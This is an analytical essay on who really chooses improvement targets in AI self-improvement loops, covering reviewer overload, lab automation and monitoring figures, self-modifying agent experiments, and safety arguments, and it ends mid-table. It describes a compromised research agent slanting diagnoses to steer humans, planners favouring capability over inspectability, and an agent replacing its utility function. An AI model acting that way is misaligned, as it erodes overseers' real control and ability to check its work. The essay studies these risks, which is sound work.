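If the principal and the agent each put in the same effort no matter who holds the right to decide, keeping that right is worth eE(1 − α) to the principal, because it matters only when both are informed and they disagree. With e = 0.9 and α = 0.7, it is worth 0.162 to a principal who is informed 60% of the time, but only 0.027 to one who is informed 10% of the time. So a reviewer who rarely knows enough to object gains very little from having the final say.

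A company can't tell from its approval records which kind of reviewer it has. A reviewer rejects a proposal when she is informed about it and disagrees, so her rejection rate is E(1 − α), where E is the share of proposals she is informed about and α is the share of those she agrees with. If she rejects 3%, she could be informed about every proposal and disagree with 3% of them, or be informed about only 10% and disagree with 30% of those.

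| | Careless reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals she understands (E) | 10% | 60% |
| Share where she and the planner want the same thing (α) | 70% | 95% |
| Share of proposals she rejects | 3% | 3% |

The careless reviewer approves many targets that she wouldn't have chosen, while the careful one mostly agrees with the planner. The company could tell the two reviewers apart by adding some poor proposals that only someone who had studied them would reject. The careful reviewer would catch about 60% of these and the careless one about 10%.

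Reviewers can also become less informed while remaining just as careful. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and subordinates reporting to several superiors. They note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it.

An improvement loop can overload its reviewer. Suppose the reviewer has time to study 30 proposals a month and the planner makes 50, so E is 0.6. If a faster planner makes 100, E falls to 0.3. With e still at 0.9, the planner's real authority rises from 36% to 63%, even though its rights haven't changed.

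### Whoever writes the diagnosis

A reviewer usually learns about problems from a diagnosis that somebody else wrote. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which facts to pass on, and he may know something that would make the principal's own investigation easier. In the simplest version, an informed principal chooses the subordinate's favourite option with probability α. An uninformed principal chooses it whenever the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability e. Sharing what he knows therefore helps the subordinate only if α is greater than e. If α is 0.7 and e is 0.9, he does better to keep quiet.

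A diagnosis can influence what gets improved even when its author has nothing to gain. Suppose a customer-service agent has failed in 40 episodes, and the manager always works on the largest group of failures. Both of the following diagnoses are correct.

| Diagnosis 1 | Failures | Diagnosis 2 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong record | 18 | Badly formatted dates | 12 |
| Badly formatted dates | 12 | Wrong record, misspelt name | 7 |
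| Scattered causes | 10 | Wrong record, two customers with one name | 6 |
| | | Wrong record, old order | 5 |
| | | Scattered causes | 10 |

The manager works on customer records after reading the first diagnosis and on dates after reading the second. She makes the decision both times, but whoever chose the categories determines what she decides. Whoever writes a diagnosis also decides which faults to leave out, and the manager can't pick a target she has never heard of.

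She can regain some control by reading a random sample of the failed episodes herself, or by asking for a second diagnosis from someone who hasn't seen the first. Either would raise E. A longer list of choices would not help much if the same planner wrote all of it.

This influence is also a security problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that anyone who compromised a research agent inside a laboratory could subtly influence the development of future systems. One way would be to slant the agent's diagnoses, because the people who then chose the wrong targets would believe the choice was their own.

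### Scales of human involvement

Researchers use several scales to describe how much of the work people have handed over to AI. The most familiar has three levels. With a human in the loop, the process waits for a person before it takes certain steps. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless a person watching it intervenes. In a closed loop, it completes a whole round without anyone taking part.

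This scale describes when a person can act, but not which rights they hold. Someone who signs off on every change is in the loop, even if E is 0.1 and the planner in effect makes most of the choices. A person can also define what counts as a problem by writing the objective for a closed loop, even if they take no further part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore asks anyone who describes self-improvement as autonomous to specify how much humans are involved and where. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly treats loop closure as a property of the whole development process, which may include human researchers, rather than simply a matter of the model's autonomy.

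*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers in China that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a five-level scale of self-improvement that puts more weight on the choice of target. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve how they improve themselves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes five levels, which it attributes to Duan and colleagues, that also run from executing improvements to improving the improvement process. It places its own loop, which improves skills for robots and similar agents, at the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth.

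The right to identify a weakness is separate from the right to decide how to fix it, so a system can move up such a scale in one respect but not the other. Live Science describes an experiment with A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried training techniques on a language model over four rounds and used the results to plan its next attempts. It had a wide choice of methods, but people had given it the model and the goal of better performance.

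Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. On Aghion and Tirole's account, the handover may be hard to see even afterward, because real authority can move while every formal right stays in place.

### What Anthropic's 26% measures

Anthropic reports how much of its AI research and development is done by AI on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of this work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of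 the measured work was at AL5.

Only AL5 explicitly includes identifying a problem and working out what needs doing, so the 26% mainly measures execution. We can infer little about targets from it, because high-level prompts can differ widely in how much they leave open. For example, "Fix the date formats" specifies the target, while "Reduce complaints about refunds" leaves the system to find one. Claude could do most of the work in both cases, and both would count as AL4.

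The figure is also self-reported. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic produced it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The second model may share the first one's errors and so misjudge Claude's contribution. The sample also includes only tasks that somebody had already decided to do, so it would probably miss a decision to leave a problem alone, even if that was the most important choice of the month.

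Benjamin Todd, quoted in the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the index anyway. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. So far, work in the index has moved up as far as AL4. None has reached AL5, where the system would also choose the problem, so the index has no data on the rate of that step.

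People can inspect only a little of this activity, as Anthropic's monitoring figures show. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, not badly chosen targets. Researchers also supervise their own agents, but with so much activity, what people know about it must depend heavily on what software selects for them.

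Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder reported from the same essay that human code review had become the new bottleneck. Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI does more and more of the work while people keep control of its direction. If the amount to review grows faster than the time available to review it, people could lose much of that control in practice, even if they keep it in name.

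Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that work on making models behave as their developers intend. In August 2026 the company gave them ten failures to fix. Because the problems were assigned, the agents could show skill at finding fixes but not at choosing what to work on.

### What OpenAI says about priorities

OpenAI makes the most direct claim about who directs research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and said that people still set the company's research priorities. This describes who holds the formal right to choose, but doesn't show how often those people start from a list that a model wrote or reject what a model suggests.

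The same report shows how quickly execution has changed. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

When experiments become cheaper to run, choosing what to improve can matter more. Turing Post observes in its account of the report that experiments that used to be impractical become worth trying, while choosing worthwhile problems remains difficult. A researcher who could run five experiments a month might have thought about each one, but if she has the money and agents to run 200, she is more likely to ask a model which ones to run.

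Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang, who says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. According to Yang, today's models can't do this, and people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. This fits the companies' own accounts, but Yang is describing what models can do, while OpenAI's statement is about what its staff let them do.

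### What outsiders have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

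Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* concludes that human researchers remain in control of the process. However, METR was measuring speed, which could double whether people choose every target or approve whatever a model suggests. If the faster pace also produces more proposals per reviewer, the overload example suggests that real authority will shift from reviewers to the models.

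The evidence behind METR's estimates varies in quality. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, and they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But they also came from Anthropic, and they cover tasks that are easy to check, which excludes choosing a research direction.

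METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the public version and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

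METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a reason to be careful with any figure that only the company has seen in full, including the 26%.

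Sarma and colleagues surveyed the industry and found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems matters because they also found no systematic reporting on how much research the laboratories have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last would be the most useful for finding out who really chooses, because a laboratory where people approve every project but nine in ten ideas come from a model would still fit the finding that no system sets its own agenda.

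Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability benchmarks, the main existing evidence, may not reflect how much AI R&D is actually automated. They propose tracking the extent of automation directly, along with whether oversight keeps pace. To track who chooses what to improve, a laboratory could start by recording who first suggested each project, who wrote the diagnosis behind it, and whether the person who approved it had looked at any of the underlying episodes. Those records would give rough estimates of E and e, which nobody has yet published for an AI laboratory.

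## Experiments in which the system picks its own target

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe people as setting the direction of their research, so their reports contain little about how well a system would choose its own targets. Some researchers have tested this on a small scale by giving an agent the means to change itself and letting it decide some or all of what to improve.

### Varying how much of the problem is given

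Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, describe an experiment that varies how much of the problem the agent has to formulate. It uses three kinds of goal:

- A named benchmark. The agent knows which test it should do better on and may ask for its score.
- A broad capability, which is reasoning, knowledge or "agentic" work (tasks with many steps and tools). The agent doesn't know which tests will measure its progress, and it gets no scores.
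- No stated direction. The instructions ask the agent to improve its capabilities without harming the ones it has, and to pick the direction and gather its own evidence of progress.

The agent starts as Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, in a bare harness with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that summarises the history when it grows too long. In a sandbox, the agent can rewrite the harness, build training data, train the model and test the results.

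A separate program called the Host Controller, which the agent cannot edit, runs the training service, stores each version and holds the final tests. When the agent submits a new version, the controller checks only that the version is valid and that it runs. Each run lasts up to ten three-hour rounds, and notes and experiments carry over between rounds.

In the "Self" runs, each accepted version of the agent makes the next change. In the other runs, a fixed outside improver changes the agent. It is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

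Qu and colleagues tested the final versions on four benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical tasks at the command line. They also used a random sample of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. The table gives the scores for Self in percent, with the change from the start in brackets.

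| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| No stated direction | 73.2 (+8.0) | 56.7 (+3.3) | 9.0 (−3.4) | 77.2 (−4.8) |
| Reasoning | 69.2 (+4.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 6.7 (−5.7) | 80.0 (−2.0) |
| Agentic work | 70.2 (+5.0) | 70.0 (+16.7) | 14.6 (+2.2) | 80.0 (−2.0) |
| Knowledge | 53.0 (−12.2) | 66.7 (+13.4) | 5.6 (−6.8) | 88.0 (+6.0) |
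| The benchmark itself (three separate runs) | – | 60.0 (+6.7) | 18.0 (+5.6) | 65.6 (−16.4) |

With no stated direction, the agent improved on two tests and got worse on the other two. Its unweighted average across the four rose by 0.8 points. This result would suit someone who mainly needs help with science, but not someone who needs reliable facts. The instructions had asked the agent to avoid such losses, but it could check for them only with its own tests.

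In this run, the agent made one accepted change, to its harness, then kept testing and analysing failures but did not replace itself again. Qu and colleagues don't report which weakness it was trying to fix, so the gain on GPQA Diamond could have been its goal or a side effect. The table also would not show whether the agent had worked on a skill that none of the four tests covers.

The broad goals poorly predicted what improved. The agentic goal raised the AIME score by 16.7 points and the knowledge goal raised it by 13.4, while the reasoning goal left it unchanged. The agent with the agentic goal did at least as well as the one with the reasoning goal on every test. The agentic instructions mention planning, recovering from failures and checking results, which could plausibly help with mathematics too.

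The knowledge run is the clearest case of one version building on another. A change to the harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The changed agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. But by the end, its GPQA Diamond score had fallen 12.2 points. The published scores don't show whether the harness or the training caused the loss.

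The worst result came from a target that people had chosen. When the goal was SimpleQA itself and the agent could ask for its score, it finished at 65.6%, well below its starting score. An agent that knows its score could go back to an earlier version, but the design doesn't require it to. The controller accepts any version that runs, and each request for a score uses up part of the round. The run is therefore better evidence about the missing acceptance gate than about the choice of target.

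Some of the other changes may be due to luck. On AIME, 16.7 points is five problems, and the 2.2-point gain on Terminal-Bench is two tasks. Qu and colleagues say they averaged three attempts per question on the other three benchmarks, but every score reported there equals a whole number of questions. Averages of three attempts are unlikely to all come out that way, so each score may be based on only one right-or-wrong result per question.

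By the usual calculation for tests of this size, the fall to 65.6% on SimpleQA is far too large to be chance. In the knowledge run, the gain on SimpleQA and the loss on GPQA Diamond are probably real. The AIME gains could easily be noise, and the results with no stated direction are borderline. Qu and colleagues report only one run for each combination of goal and improver, so a second run might have picked a different target and produced different results.

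### Stronger improvers did not reliably do better

The table compares how well GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and a model with 27 billion parameters choose changes, using scores in percent on the tests closest to each goal.

| Goal | Test | Start | Self | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated direction | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 73.2 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| No stated direction | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
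| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Agentic work | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| Hours used, of 30 | | | 24.9–29.0 | 1.2–1.3 | 3.9–7.0 |

The outside improvers, Sol and Astra, did better than Self in some runs with a named benchmark. Sol reached 70.0% on AIME, against 60.0% for Self, and Sol and Astra both beat Self on SimpleQA. But Astra lowered the agent's Terminal-Bench score to 6.7%, about half of where it started, even though Astra could request that score while working.

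Sol used little more than one of its 30 hours in each run without a named benchmark. In that time it produced eight to ten accepted versions of the harness, and the agent's GPQA Diamond score fell in all four runs. Hours are a rough guide to effort, though, because Astra took less time than Self but made more tool calls per run (597 to 902, compared with 161 to 454).

Qu and colleagues suggest that the results may be partly because the outside improvers' runs were short and none ended with a retrained model. Another possibility is that these improvers built harnesses that would have suited a stronger model. Self works inside the harness it is changing, so it encounters that harness's faults directly.

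### Choosing a target without scores

The agents in RSI-Env had to devise their own tests when they had no benchmark. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, use a different source of evidence, which is the agent's experience of editing itself. A round of SelfSearch goes as follows:

1. The agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of two earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the changes.
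2. It looks for the most important limitation that these records support and plans one revision to address it.
3. It edits the copy and checks that it works.
4. The edited copy becomes the agent for the next round, and the record of the session becomes new evidence.

Two lines of agents run side by side for ten rounds and read each other's records. One has instructions to look for missing abilities, and the other to look for better ways to change course when a plan fails. The starting agent edits itself once under each instruction to produce the first records, and the system then discards the edits.

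Yang and colleagues ran one search with GPT models and another with DeepSeek models, and tested the final agents on three coding benchmarks. In all six combinations of benchmark and model family, the average score of the two final agents beat the starting agent's score. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where one of the GPT agents scored 55.1%, compared with 43.8% for the starting agent. Of the twelve individual results, ten were better than the starting agent's, one was equal and one was worse.

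The search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek and $6.52 with GPT. Yang and colleagues also ran searches that tested every candidate on ten programming tasks. These cost $7.53 to $12.35 and produced agents of similar quality.

Unlike Qu and colleagues, they list what the agents chose to work on. In the early rounds, the GPT agents built tools for replacing an exact piece of text and for viewing selected lines of a file, and in round six they added a text search with limited output. These were sensible targets, similar to tools that people had already found useful for coding agents. But both GPT lines spent four of their last five rounds on a tool for reading the records of earlier editing sessions, and the final agents did not use it on any of the 269 test tasks.

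Both the evidence and the instructions favoured this choice. The agents had no records of ordinary work, so the only difficulties they could find were in editing agents and reading long records. The researchers had also told the GPT agents to aim for "greater ability to improve agents, including itself". The DeepSeek agents, which were told to prioritise ordinary tasks, built no such reader. But the two searches also used different models, so the instructions may not be the only reason for the difference.

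The records seem to help a little. On SWE-bench Verified, the DeepSeek agents averaged 86.7% with the records and 83.8% without them, compared with 81.7% for the starting agent. A version that kept the original agent as the improver throughout also scored 83.8%. With GPT, the full method scored only 1.2 points above the starting agent, and both reduced versions scored slightly below it. Yang and colleagues say further work should check how consistently independent searches produce such gains.

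*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses no scores, but its system chooses new targets for every task. The agent first attempts the task. A second model, the editor, reads the attempt and drafts two revised harnesses. One changes how the agent works, for example by making it check its output, and the other adds knowledge or procedures for the subject. The agent tries the task again with each. The editor compares the attempts and combines the changes that seem to have helped, and the agent uses the combined harness for its final answer.

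The system then stores the harness and any lessons in a library. The next task starts from the original harness, but the editor can consult the library when it decides what to change.

In one example, the agent had to prepare documents from several files of schedules and budgets. It never compared the figures across the files or reopened its finished documents. The editor identified both faults and added a checking script, among other changes, and the score rose from 43.1 to 77.8.

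Xu and colleagues tried Harness² with two models and two starting harnesses on three benchmarks of professional work. One round of changes raised scores in all twelve combinations. The largest gains were 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, which covers coding, web and office tasks, and 11.8 points on a legal benchmark.

The editor is told to write verified facts about the current task into the harness, such as which column in one file matches which column in another. The agent then starts its final attempt with part of the work done, so some of these gains don't reflect new capabilities. A better test of lasting improvement is whether the library helps on other tasks. A library built on one benchmark, JobBench, raised scores in the three parts of WorkBuddy-Bench by 0.6, 0.5 and 2.9 points.

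In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the changes to the harness, and a different model did the tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore also had each of five models edit its own harness. All five improved on all three benchmarks.

In two of their other experiments, the editor revised the harness without seeing any attempt at the task or using the library. The agent's coding score fell from 73.4 to 63.2 and its web score from 69.9 to 65.0, so an editor that guesses at an agent's faults can evidently make the agent worse. This need not happen with every design, since ELITE also picks its targets without seeing any attempts, and it improved its agent a great deal.

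In the other experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the two specialised editors with two general ones that were not told what kind of change to look for. The JobBench score fell from 36.0 to 32.3, while the original harness scored 31.5. Most of the gain therefore disappeared when the editors could choose more freely, though scores on this benchmark vary by about two points from run to run.

### Practice at choosing and making changes

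A system might choose its targets badly at first and get better with practice. *Hyperagents* tests this by letting the system modify its own improver. Each program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is just to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the number of rounds left and the results of earlier versions, including their scores on the training tasks.

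The archive and the choice of parents work much as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The researchers ran each experiment five times, and these figures are medians on tasks the system had not seen. In one experiment, the system both predicted whether a conference accepted a paper and designed rewards for training a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, its accuracy in predicting acceptance had risen from 0 to 0.71, and its robot score from 0.06 to 0.37. When the meta agent could not change, accuracy was 0 and the robot score was 0.21.

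The starting score of 0 on papers is misleading, because the agent's answers were in the wrong format. Some of the early improvement came from fixing the format.

The meta agent wrote tools to help it choose what to change, including a record of each version's scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one stored note, it recorded that the latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time, which it attributed to an earlier correction that had gone too far. In its note for the next change, it planned stricter grounds for rejection and set a target accuracy of 62% to 64%. The system diagnosed a fault and set its own target, within a task and a scoring method that people had given it.

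The researchers tested whether such skills carry over by giving the evolved programs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the meta agent from changing further and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
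| Both parts | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so it had become much better at producing improvements. The experiment doesn't separate choosing a good change from carrying it out. The grader at first gave its answers in the wrong format, and a meta agent that had already dealt with this fault on paper review had an advantage.

The advantage shrank when the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, programs that started with the earlier experience scored 0.64 and those that started without it scored 0.61, which is not a statistically significant difference. Experience may mainly help a system find the first useful targets sooner.

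### What the designers kept for themselves

All four designs give the system some choice of target, but people narrowed that choice in different ways.

| Design | What the system chose | What its designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| RSI-Env with no stated direction | The direction, the method and its own tests | The final tests, the rule for accepting versions and the time limit |
| SelfSearch | Which limitation to address in each round | The model weights, the program that runs the agent, the goal and the two search directions |
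| Harness² | Which faults to address in each task | The model weights, the instructions for each stage and the two kinds of change |
| *Hyperagents* | Any change to the program, including the improver | The model weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

Much of this narrowing comes from the instructions. In Harness², the editor must be able to name the moment in an attempt that justifies each change. It should look first for points where repeated attempts went differently, then for failures that every attempt shares, and last for risks that haven't yet caused harm. People wrote this ranking rule, which is the kind a planner uses. Yang and colleagues refined SelfSearch's goal and guidance over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did, though they didn't test the pilot agents on benchmarks.

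The acceptance gate can be weak even when the designers protect it well. In *Exo*, a system described by Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), an agent rewrites its harness while it works and can also revise its strategy for further improvement. It can't erase its history or bypass the "guardian" that activates new versions. But by default the guardian checks only that the new version builds, much like the check in RSI-Env, so a bad choice of target can pass.

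### Whether the systems chose well

These experiments suggest that current systems can find useful targets when they have records of real attempts. The targets are mostly local faults in tools and procedures, such as a search that returns too much text or a document that nobody checked. There is much less evidence about larger choices, such as whether to work on science or factual accuracy. Of the four experiments, only RSI-Env left that choice open, and it did so in one run for each improver.

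A good final score is also weak evidence of a good choice, because the system may have carried out a poor choice well. To separate the choice from its execution, researchers could give the same system several targets in turn, including its own pick, a person's pick and a random one from the same list. Each target would get the same budget and be scored on the same unseen tests. None of the four experiments made this comparison.

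*Hyperagents* comes closest to letting a system pick its own target, though people still chose the tasks. Its system could rewrite the procedure that turns results into suggested changes. In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, people rewrote that procedure for each new kind of work. The self-rewriting system scored 0.71 on papers and 0.37 on the robot task, compared with 0.59 and 0.35 for the version people had adapted. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the system at best matched the human design.

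These experiments don't test why a system picks its target. It would earn the same score whether it picked the target because its instructions implied it or for some purpose of its own. Telling these apart would require situations where the two purposes lead to different choices, and the experiments weren't designed to create any. The GPT agents worked at length on tools for studying their own revisions, but their prompt asked for this, so the work doesn't show a drive towards self-improvement.

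## Is it safe for a system to choose its own targets?

A system that finds useful targets in a short experiment may still be a bad choice to run hundreds of rounds. The argument against leaving the choice to it has four premises:

1. More capability serves almost any goal, so a goal-directed system has reason to prefer targets that make it generally stronger.
2. Problem signals don't single out one best target, so the preferences of whoever chooses fill the gap.
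3. What the loop improves first affects how well people can check later rounds.
4. The changed system makes the next choice, so a bias can compound.

If all four hold, a system could end up stronger and harder to check than people would have wanted, even though each change looked reasonable at the time.

### Why general strength is attractive

The first premise comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract this. He gave the reason in a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A better algorithm or a faster way of learning helps with everything the system does afterwards, whether its goal is to win at chess or to answer customers.

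How much this matters depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose that fixing date formats immediately removes 10 failures per thousand requests, while a better diagnosis tool removes none by itself but makes each later fix remove 3 more. A planner that counts only the next release will fix the dates. But after four later fixes, the tool's contribution reaches 12 failures per thousand, and after 20 it reaches 60. A conscientious engineer would build the tool too, so a preference for general strength isn't evidence of a bad goal. Many different goals lead to this choice, so we can't tell much from it about which goal the system has.

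LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as systems whose goal is to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible, but few developers would build either.

A better objection is that current planners may have no lasting goals. A language-model planner receives a prompt, proposes a target and stops. It may keep nothing for the next round except some files.

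This is a good reason to doubt that today's planners seek strength for their own purposes. However, the search around a planner can favour strength even if the planner has no goals. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, favours agents whose whole line of descendants does well. People wrote that selection rule and can change it, so the problem is easier to fix than a goal inside the model would be.

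### What fills the gap

The second premise is hard to deny, since counting failures can't determine how much worse a misdirected refund is than a badly formatted date. The "preferences" that decide this may come from the wording of a prompt, the order of a list or habits the model picked up in training, so they need not be desires.

People can respond by limiting which targets a system may choose. They might let it choose among faults in its search tools and written procedures, but not let it change its monitors or the formula that ranks its targets. This should work well when the dangerous choices are easy to name, but it works less well when a seemingly harmless choice, such as improving a search tool, also makes the system more capable in general.

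Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop a highly capable system. He suggested that a system that could not edit its own code might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. His objection applies to systems that have both a lasting goal and the skill to pursue it, so it is weaker for a planner that lacks either.

### Two deficits at the same price

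The third premise concerns the order in which a system fixes its deficits. A customer-service agent might have two: it mishandles requests that involve several orders, and it doesn't record why it refuses refunds. Each deficit draws 50 complaints a month and takes a week to fix. Fixing the first raises the agent's test score by two points. Fixing the second doesn't change the agent's decisions, but it cuts the time a reviewer needs to check a refusal from 20 minutes to 5. Reviewers with 100 hours a month could then check 1,200 refusals instead of 300.

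| Rule for choosing | Which deficit comes first |
|---|---|
| Most complaints | Tie |
| Largest gain in test score | Several orders |
| Greatest general capability | Several orders |
| Most decisions that people can check | Missing reasons |

Most of the loops described so far would fix how the agent handles several orders. SICA's formula, for example, rewards score, low cost and speed, but not ease of inspection. So the agent can become harder to supervise, relative to what it can do, even if no planner has aims of its own.

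The usual answer is that an acceptance gate can reject bad changes, but the gate evaluates only the change submitted to it, not the one that the planner postponed. The better handling of several orders is a good change, so a gate should accept it even though the planner postponed another change.

A gate can even reject a fix that helps reviewers find faults. A gate like CARE's averages simulation accuracy with the share of conversations that have no confirmed fault. If accuracy is 94% and reviewers confirm faults in 2% of conversations, the score is 96. If better records then let reviewers confirm faults in 3%, the score falls to 95.5 and the gate keeps the old version, even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

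Postponing improvements to the records for a week does little harm. But if another fix that raises scores is always available, the records never improve, and people approve every later change with the weaker form of checking.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

An outside reviewer could learn nothing from one such choice, because either option is defensible. She would need to see a series of choices between closely matched fixes. If a planner with no preference picks the fix that raises scores half the time, she would need roughly the following number of pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a preference.

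| How often the planner picks the higher score | Close pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |

Real pairs are rarely this close. If one round in five has a suitable pair, detecting a 70% preference would take about 250 rounds. The planner may also write the diagnoses, and then any deficit it leaves out will never appear in a pair.

The reviewer could give a copy of the planner many invented pairs, without waiting for real ones, and record only its choices, which takes far less work than carrying out the changes. In half of the pairs she could swap the effects, so that better records raise the score and better handling of orders helps reviewers. That would show whether the planner picks whichever change raises the score or just picks changes to how orders are handled.

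Even then, she would learn that a preference exists but not where it comes from. Indifference may also be the wrong standard. A company that mainly wants better service might be happy for the planner to choose the higher score 80% of the time, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable before looking at the results.

### Steady biases and random errors

One objection to the fourth premise is that a planner's errors may cancel out, and random errors largely do. If each round randomly makes a system one step easier or harder to inspect, the system will typically be about 10 steps from where it started after 100 rounds, and about 32 after 1,000. If the planner chooses the wrong direction 60% of the time, the average drift is 20 steps after 100 rounds and 200 after 1,000. A small bias can therefore be hard to distinguish from random errors at first but outweigh them later.

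This shows that a bias can accumulate. To compound, each change would also have to strengthen the bias that produced it. SelfSearch's GPT agents returned to the same kind of tool round after round, but their instructions also stayed the same, so the repetition doesn't show that the bias was growing. This premise has the least experimental support of the four.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Theory can partly answer what happens to a system's goals when it rewrites itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an idealised agent that can change itself as well as act on the world. At every step, it chooses an action and also chooses either its next policy (its rule for acting) or its next utility function (which scores how good each outcome is).

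They compare three kinds of agent. Let u be the utility function, V the expected value of the future and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. The agents value an option by the expected value of

- next u + γV(current policy), for a "hedonistic" agent
- current u + γV(current policy), for an "ignorant" agent
- current u + γV(next policy), for a "realistic" agent

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose γ is 0.9, playing well earns an average of 0.6 per move, and an agent with the new function would play carelessly and average 0.1 per move under the old function. The values below include utility from the next move onwards.

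| Agent | Value of exploiting the bug | Value of playing on | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Replaces its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
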